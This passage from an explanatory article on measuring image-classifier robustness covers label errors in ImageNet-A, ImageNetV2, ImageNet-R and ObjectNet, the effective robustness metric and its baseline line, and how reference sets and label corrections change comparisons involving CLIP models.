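When answers are restricted to 200 classes, the screen lets through only 2.3% of the images. At that pass rate, the curve predicts 60.4% wrong labels, more than twice the measured share. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the prediction is within 4 points of the measured share. The restriction rules out confusions with the other 800 classes, so fewer images pass. But these confusions seem to be about as common on correctly labelled images as on wrongly labelled ones, so ruling them out lowers the pass rate without much increasing the share of wrong labels among the images that pass.

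The correctly labelled images that remain after filtering tend to show small objects. The labelled object typically covers 21% of the picture, compared with 44% for all images of the 200 classes. This fits the large gains from cropping on ImageNet-A.

The share of wrong labels also depends on the strength of the classifier. With the same rule and the same 200 answers, 14.1% of the images that remain after screening with AlexNet have wrong labels, compared with 56.9% after screening with BEiTv2-Large, although only 58 images remain in the second case. Rebuilding ImageNet-A with a current model would probably produce many more wrong labels than Hendrycks and colleagues got with a ResNet-50.

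### An audit of ImageNet-A itself

The replay uses ImageNet's images and skips the final manual selection, so it can't show how many labels in the released ImageNet-A are wrong. To check this, Guo had a volunteer review 200 ImageNet-A images. The volunteer saw each image with its label and a definition of the class, but not any model's prediction.

Of the 140 images that the volunteer could judge, 10% had a wrong label, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%. This is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole, and the 6.5% for the same 200 classes also lies inside the interval. The released set therefore shows no measurable excess of wrong labels. Hendrycks and colleagues probably removed many mislabeled images when they picked the final set by hand.

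The estimate relies on one volunteer, who marked the other 60 images as unclear. The share of wrong labels would be 7% if all of those labels were right and 37% if all were wrong. Guo also mixed in 30 ImageNet pictures with known correct labels. The volunteer never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones, and correcting for this raises the estimate from 10% to 14%.

Two chat models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, checked a larger sample of 600 images, and both called the label wrong on only 4.0% of them. This is weak evidence that ImageNet-A has fewer wrong labels than the volunteer thought, because the two models together caught one of the 14 errors the volunteer had found.

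### How much of each gap wrong labels could explain

If a share e of a test set's labels is wrong, correcting them can raise a classifier's accuracy by at most e. The gain equals e only if the classifier names the right object in every mislabelled picture. The robustness gap usually shrinks by less than e, since correcting the reference set's labels tends to raise accuracy there too.

ImageNetV2 has the best data. Guo cites a relabelling of all 10,000 images by Anzaku and colleagues (2024), which finds 11.9% wrong labels, about as many as in ImageNet. Guo's counts for a ResNet-50 also make it possible to leave out the wrongly labelled images on both sides:

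| Images counted | Errors on ImageNet | Errors on ImageNetV2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.5% | 36.8% | 13.3 |
| Only those with a correct label | 19.2% | 30.5% | 11.3 |

Wrong labels would thus explain about 2 of the 13.3 points, and perhaps less. The ImageNet column uses ReImageNet, whereas Anzaku and colleagues followed a procedure closer to ReaL's, and ReaL finds more errors in ImageNet. If ReaL is used for ImageNet instead, Guo's fitted curve implies a gap of about 14 points on the correctly labelled images, so wrong labels would explain none of the 13.3 points. Selection bias is a much better explanation for ImageNetV2 than label errors. The two effects overlap, because workers are less likely to pick a mislabelled image, so they shouldn't be added together.

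On ImageNet-A, a 10% label error rate could account for at most 10 points of a ResNet-50's 88-point gap, and even the extreme figure of 37% would leave more than half of it. The same 10% matters much more for the strongest models. The best of Guo's 103 classifiers gets 8.5% of the sampled images wrong, which is less than the volunteer's estimate of wrong labels, so most of its remaining errors could be due to mislabelled images. Until somebody relabels the set, a difference of a point or two between two such models on ImageNet-A is weak evidence that one is more robust.

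For ImageNet-R, the only estimate of the share of wrong labels is the two-model one, at least 1.5%. If the true share is close to that, wrong labels account for little of a ResNet-50's 56-point gap, but these studies don't set an upper limit. ImageNet itself offers some independent evidence that renditions are hard. ReImageNet marks 410 single-class images as toys, drawings or other renditions. With corrected labels, the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested are 1.3 to 9.8 points less accurate on these images than on single-class images in general. The two sets aren't matched by class, however, and some classes, such as "triceratops", contain only renditions.

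For ObjectNet, the minimum is 2.3%, compared with an original drop of 40 to 45 points. Each worker photographed an object on request, so the label should usually identify the object correctly. Guo's volunteer rejected 66% of the labels on 32 ObjectNet pictures, but those pictures don't represent the whole dataset. They came from ImageNet-Hard, which includes them because CLIP failed on every crop, and some of the objects may have been unrecognisable.

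Incomplete labels are a larger unknown for ObjectNet than wrong ones. Each photograph has only one label, so an evaluator can't tell whether a classifier that missed a labelled banana correctly named a toaster in the same photograph. Multi-label scoring would show this, but annotators would have to list the other ImageNet objects in all 18,574 photographs.

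## From a gap to a claim about robustness

Once the evaluator has settled the classes, answers, crops and labels, each model has one accuracy on the reference set and one on the shifted test set. Papers usually go further and claim that one model is more robust than another, or that a training method improves robustness. The same accuracies can support opposite claims, depending on how the evaluator combines them.

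### Four summaries of two accuracies

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented models. Model A falls from 80% on the reference set to 75% on the shifted set, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. B is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points while A loses 5, so they would call A more robust.

There are four common ways to summarise such a pair of accuracies:

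- shifted accuracy, which ignores the reference set;
- the robustness gap, in percentage points;
- the relative drop, or the gap divided by the reference accuracy;
- effective robustness, or shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same reference accuracy.

The table adds a third invented model, C. The expected accuracies come from an example formula explained below.

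| Model | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap in points | Relative drop | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 | 6.3% | 68.7% | +6.3 |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 | 15.6% | 83.2% | −7.2 |
| C | 60% | 54% | 6 | 10.0% | 45.2% | +8.8 |

B has the highest shifted accuracy, A has the smallest gap and relative drop, and C has the highest effective robustness. C loses one point more than A, but an ordinary model would lose about 15 points at 60% reference accuracy and about 11 at 80%.

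Someone who wants to classify photographs like those in the shifted set should pick B, because it gets the most right. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a method helps on shifted images beyond making the model more accurate in general.

The term "effective robustness" doesn't identify the measure on its own. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses it for shifted accuracy divided by reference accuracy, which is 1 minus the relative drop. By that definition, A scores 94% and C scores 90%.

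### The line behind effective robustness

Taori and colleagues define effective robustness with a baseline function β, which gives the expected shifted accuracy for a reference accuracy x:

```
effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(reference accuracy)
β(x) = expit(w × logit(x) + b)
logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))
```

The fraction x / (1 − x) is the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4, or four right answers for every wrong one. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and expit turns a logit back into an accuracy.

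The evaluator finds w and b by plotting the two logits of many ordinary models against each other and fitting a straight line. Taori and colleagues used only models trained on ImageNet's standard training set without any technique meant to improve robustness. They chose the logit scale because it gave the straightest lines. It also stretches the range near 100% accuracy, where going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors. Going from 50% to 51% hardly changes that number.

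The table above uses w = 1 and b = −0.6, which means that the shift multiplies an ordinary model's odds by about 0.55. For model A, the calculation is

```
logit(0.80)            = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.386
1.386 − 0.6            = 0.786
expit(0.786)           = 0.687, or 68.7%
effective robustness   = 75.0 − 68.7 = +6.3 points
```

EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student training has 88.3% accuracy on ImageNet. An ordinary model at that level would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, but this one loses 7.5, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

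The measure's reliability depends on how well the line fits. The line accounts for about 100% of the variation in shifted accuracy among ordinary models on ImageNetV2 and about 95% on ObjectNet. ImageNet-A needs two lines because the trend bends at the accuracy of a ResNet-50.

### Changing the reference without refitting the line

The line applies only to accuracies measured in the same way as those used to fit it. A ResNet-50 has 76% accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 92.1% on the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, and 36.1% on ImageNet-R itself. Suppose an evaluator fits a line to 1,000-class accuracies, with a slope of 1, and the ResNet-50 lies exactly on it. The evaluator then switches to the 200-class reference accuracy but keeps the old line:

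```
β(x) = expit(logit(x) − 1.724)

reference 76.0%:   expected 36.1%,   effective robustness = 36.1 − 36.1 =   0.0
reference 92.1%:   expected 67.5%,   effective robustness = 36.1 − 67.5 = −31.4
```

The network now looks extremely fragile, although its answers have not changed. The opposite mistake, entering the 1,000-class accuracy into a line fitted to 200-class accuracies (again with a slope of 1), gives the same ResNet-50 a false effective robustness of +22.8 points. An evaluator could easily make either mistake by taking a published line and adding a model whose reference accuracy comes from another paper.

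Refitting the line solves the problem because the ordinary models' accuracies change too. Taori and colleagues plotted their results both with matched classes and with accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set, refitting the line each time, and their conclusions held. Matching the classes therefore matters much less for effective robustness than for the gap, as long as the evaluator refits the line.

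### Changes that affect some models more than others

Suppose a change in scoring doubles every model's odds of a correct answer on the shifted set. Every shifted logit and b then rise by ln 2, so each model stays the same distance from the line on the logit scale. Effective robustness in percentage points still changes, because the same distance covers fewer points near 100%. Model A's accuracy would rise from 75% to 85.7% and its expected accuracy from 68.7% to 81.4%, so its effective robustness would fall from 6.3 to 4.3 points.

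Real changes in protocol are never this uniform, but some are close. Cropping images to Borji's object boxes raised the accuracy of nearly all the BiT networks by 4 to 7 points and hardly changed their order. For networks this similar, cropping changes the gap much more than it changes any comparison between them.

Other changes favour one kind of model. Switching to ObjectNet's own class names raised CLIP's accuracy on that dataset by 2.3 points, but a classifier with fixed outputs can't make this switch. If the line is fitted to fixed-output classifiers, it doesn't move, and all 2.3 points count as extra effective robustness for CLIP.

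A change to the reference set can have the opposite effect. Volkov and colleagues' corrected ImageNet labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6% but left EVA-02's almost unchanged. On the example line above, the higher reference accuracy would raise GPT-5.4's expected accuracy on the shifted set by about 6 points. Its effective robustness would fall by the same amount unless corrections to the shifted set also raised its score there.

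An evaluator can check for this by measuring the effect of a protocol change separately for each kind of model. The average effect may be large without changing how the kinds compare, and it can be near zero when one kind gains and another loses.

### What 204 models showed in 2020

Taori and colleagues measured the effective robustness of 204 ImageNet models. The ordinary models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, mostly lay close to the line. Newer architectures did better on shifted images, but only by about as much as expected from their higher ImageNet accuracy.

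Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, poorly predicted robustness on new photographs. Among non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to these corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several of the natural shifts, but the gains were small and uneven. The table shows some ImageNetV2 results.

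| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images from 11,000 classes | 76.2% | +2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1% | +1.54 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 300 million images collected by Google | 88.3% | +1.11 |
| ResNet-101 | the same 300 million images | 79.2% | −0.23 |
| BiT-M R101x3 | the full ImageNet collection | 84.8% | −1.35 |

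Three ResNet-50s trained on ordinary ImageNet images scored −0.36, −0.56 and −0.77 on the same measure. Differences of a few tenths of a point can therefore arise without any robustness technique, and the largest gain in the table is only a few times bigger.

Taori and colleagues also trained some models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's training images and others on fewer classes. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the line. More images of the same kind therefore don't seem to improve effective robustness, at least up to the size of ImageNet. So the kind of images in the larger collections may matter more than their number.

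The effects on ImageNet-R are much larger. The best model trained on extra data reached +29.1 points, although that data may include drawings and cartoons. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reached +10.2 points without extra data. This is close to the 10.8-point reduction in its gap because the combination hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images. DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, so the evidence supports a claim about robustness to renditions but not about robustness in general.

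Like the gap, effective robustness can improve while a model gets worse on shifted images. If adversarial training turned model A into model C, effective robustness would rise from 6.3 to 8.8 points, but shifted accuracy would fall from 75% to 54%. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy with the method minus the shifted accuracy of the same model without it. (This is unrelated to the relative drop.)

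Taori and colleagues' video tests score a model on the worst of several neighbouring frames. On one of these tests, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the relative robustness of the ResNet-50s averaged −8.5. Taori and colleagues consider a method useful only if both measures are positive.

### A second reference set for CLIP

ImageNet accuracy is a questionable baseline for a model that was not trained on ImageNet. Training on the same kind of pictures as the reference set raises an ImageNet classifier's reference accuracy. A CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy reached it without this advantage, so it may be more accurate on other pictures. It would then lie above the line even if its training method did nothing in particular to improve robustness.

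Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They trained some models on ImageNet, and trained CLIP-type models on 15 million captioned images from one of two large collections, YFCC and LAION. They trained others on mixtures of ImageNet and either collection. YFCC and LAION have captions but no class labels, so Shi and colleagues automatically matched the captions to ImageNet's class names and set aside a test set from each collection.

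The first comparison was between 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 trained on YFCC, all tested on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models generally appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the reference was the YFCC test set.

Shi and colleagues therefore used both reference accuracies, x and y, to predict the shifted accuracy:

```
β(x, y) = expit(w_x × logit(x) + w_y × logit(y) + b)
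```

This fits a plane instead of a line. A CLIP model with 50% accuracy on ImageNet and 65% on the LAION test set is compared with the fit's prediction for that pair of accuracies, not with every model that gets 50% on ImageNet. The table gives the average effective robustness of 14 CLIP models trained on LAION, in percentage points.

| Shifted test set | ImageNet as the only reference | ImageNet and LAION as references |
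|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | +4.24 | +1.77 |
| Average | +5.96 | 0.00 |

For the YFCC models, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points. The plane also predicted shifted accuracy much better than the line, reducing the average prediction error from 9.2 to 1.3 points for ImageNet-R and the models involving LAION. Shi and colleagues left out ImageNet-A because its images were selected for being misclassified.

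An average near zero is fairly weak evidence, because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to the CLIP models as well as the ImageNet models. Taori and colleagues fitted their line only to ordinary models, so the fitting did not minimise other models' distance from it. A better test uses CLIP models left out of the fit. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30. But it was still 7.49 points on ImageNet-R, which small negative values on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet partly offset in the average. The second reference set therefore removes most of CLIP's apparent advantage, though perhaps not all of it.

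The result also leaves CLIP's shifted accuracy unchanged. If LAION contains many sketches, training on it could improve accuracy on both the LAION test set and ImageNet-Sketch. The improvement would then count as expected on the plane, but the model would still recognise more sketches. Shi and colleagues' result is evidence against the claim that CLIP's training method adds robustness beyond the effect of its data, but it doesn't rule out that CLIP is better than an ImageNet classifier on cartoons.

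Their method also requires knowing each model's training data, so it can't be used on models whose data is private. The training distribution is also unclear for some techniques, such as WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. WiSE-FT models pre-trained on LAION kept an average effective robustness of 4.68 points with both references, but Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this.

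*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives some evidence that language matters too. Vision-language models take 14 of the top 15 places for shifted accuracy in its comparison, and the best reaches 87%, compared with 79% for the best self-supervised model trained on a large dataset. The paper concludes that training data size can't be the only reason and that language probably contributes. But two datasets of similar size can contain very different images, and this comparison of raw accuracies doesn't control for that, so Shi and colleagues' explanation could still be right.

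### Corrected answers and a change of sign

Label corrections can also affect effective robustness. Guo measured this on ImageNet-Hard, using a line fitted to 67 conventional classifiers. The average effective robustness of 22 CLIP-type zero-shot models was −3.7 points with the benchmark's original answers and +2.1 with corrected answers added. The corrections therefore make these models appear more robust than conventional classifiers instead of less.

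The two halves of the benchmark behave very differently:

| Part of ImageNet-Hard | Source of the corrections | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from ImageNet | human annotators | −12.5 | −8.4 |
| Images from other sources | two chat models | +6.5 | +14.7 |
| Whole benchmark | both | −3.7 | +2.1 |

The corrections help the zero-shot models in both halves, but the sign doesn't change in either. The overall sign depends on each half's share of the images. If the total is an average of the two halves weighted by those shares, it is positive with the original answers only when the other sources make up more than about 66% of the benchmark. With the corrected answers, 36% is enough. Their actual share is 46%, so the corrections would change the total from negative to positive.

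The human-corrected half is the better evidence, and the zero-shot models remain well below the line there. In the other half, the chat models chose from candidate classes that a CLIP-type model had helped to propose, which could favour similar models. However, leaving out the three models that proposed candidates hardly changes the overall result, which moves from −3.9 to +1.9.

Guo also kept ImageNet's original labels for the reference accuracy. Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels raised the accuracy of SigLIP2-g, a CLIP-like model, more than that of EVA-02. Correcting the reference labels too would therefore probably raise the zero-shot models' expected accuracy and cancel part of their gain.

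Guo suggests that ImageNet-Hard's wrong labels may lower CLIP-like models' scores most, because the dataset was screened with CLIP, but hasn't tested this. The 14 models with large-scale pretraining and an ImageNet output layer moved only from +1.3 to +2.8 points.

### Which claims depend most on the protocol

The size of the gap is the most sensitive to the evaluator's choices. A change that affects every model equally can alter the gap by many points, even when it provides no new evidence about which model is better.

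Rankings by accuracy are more stable than rankings by effective robustness when the answers in ImageNet-Hard are corrected. Guo compares the rankings before and after correction using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. On the whole of ImageNet-Hard, tau is 0.90 for accuracy, so about 5% of pairs change order, and 0.51 for effective robustness, so about a quarter do. This makes sense because effective robustness subtracts the accuracy expected of each model, which leaves smaller differences that a modest correction can reverse.

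Accuracy rankings are less stable among chat models. In Kisel and colleagues' tests, the order of these models changed with the answer format. A ranking that holds among ImageNet classifiers may therefore not hold when the comparison includes CLIP or a chat model.

Evidence that a method helps depends mainly on the comparison. If evaluators train the same network with and without the method and score both versions under the same rules, most protocol effects apply to both. They still have to check whether the method merely raised accuracy everywhere. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), which adapts CLIP while it processes test images, infers robustness to natural shifts from higher accuracy than earlier methods on four shifted sets. Its lead over the strongest of them is 0.7 points on ImageNetV2 and 0.8 to 1.7 points on the other three. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNetV2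 rises by about 1.1 points for each point gained on ImageNet, so an ordinary improvement of about 0.6 points on ImageNet could produce the ImageNetV2 lead.

Claims that compare models with different training data are harder to defend. In Shi and colleagues' study, the choice of reference set decided which group looked more robust, even though the models' answers on the shifted images did not change. Reporting accuracy on the missing reference set as well can separate some of the effect of the data from the effect of the method. A more direct test would train both methods on the same images.
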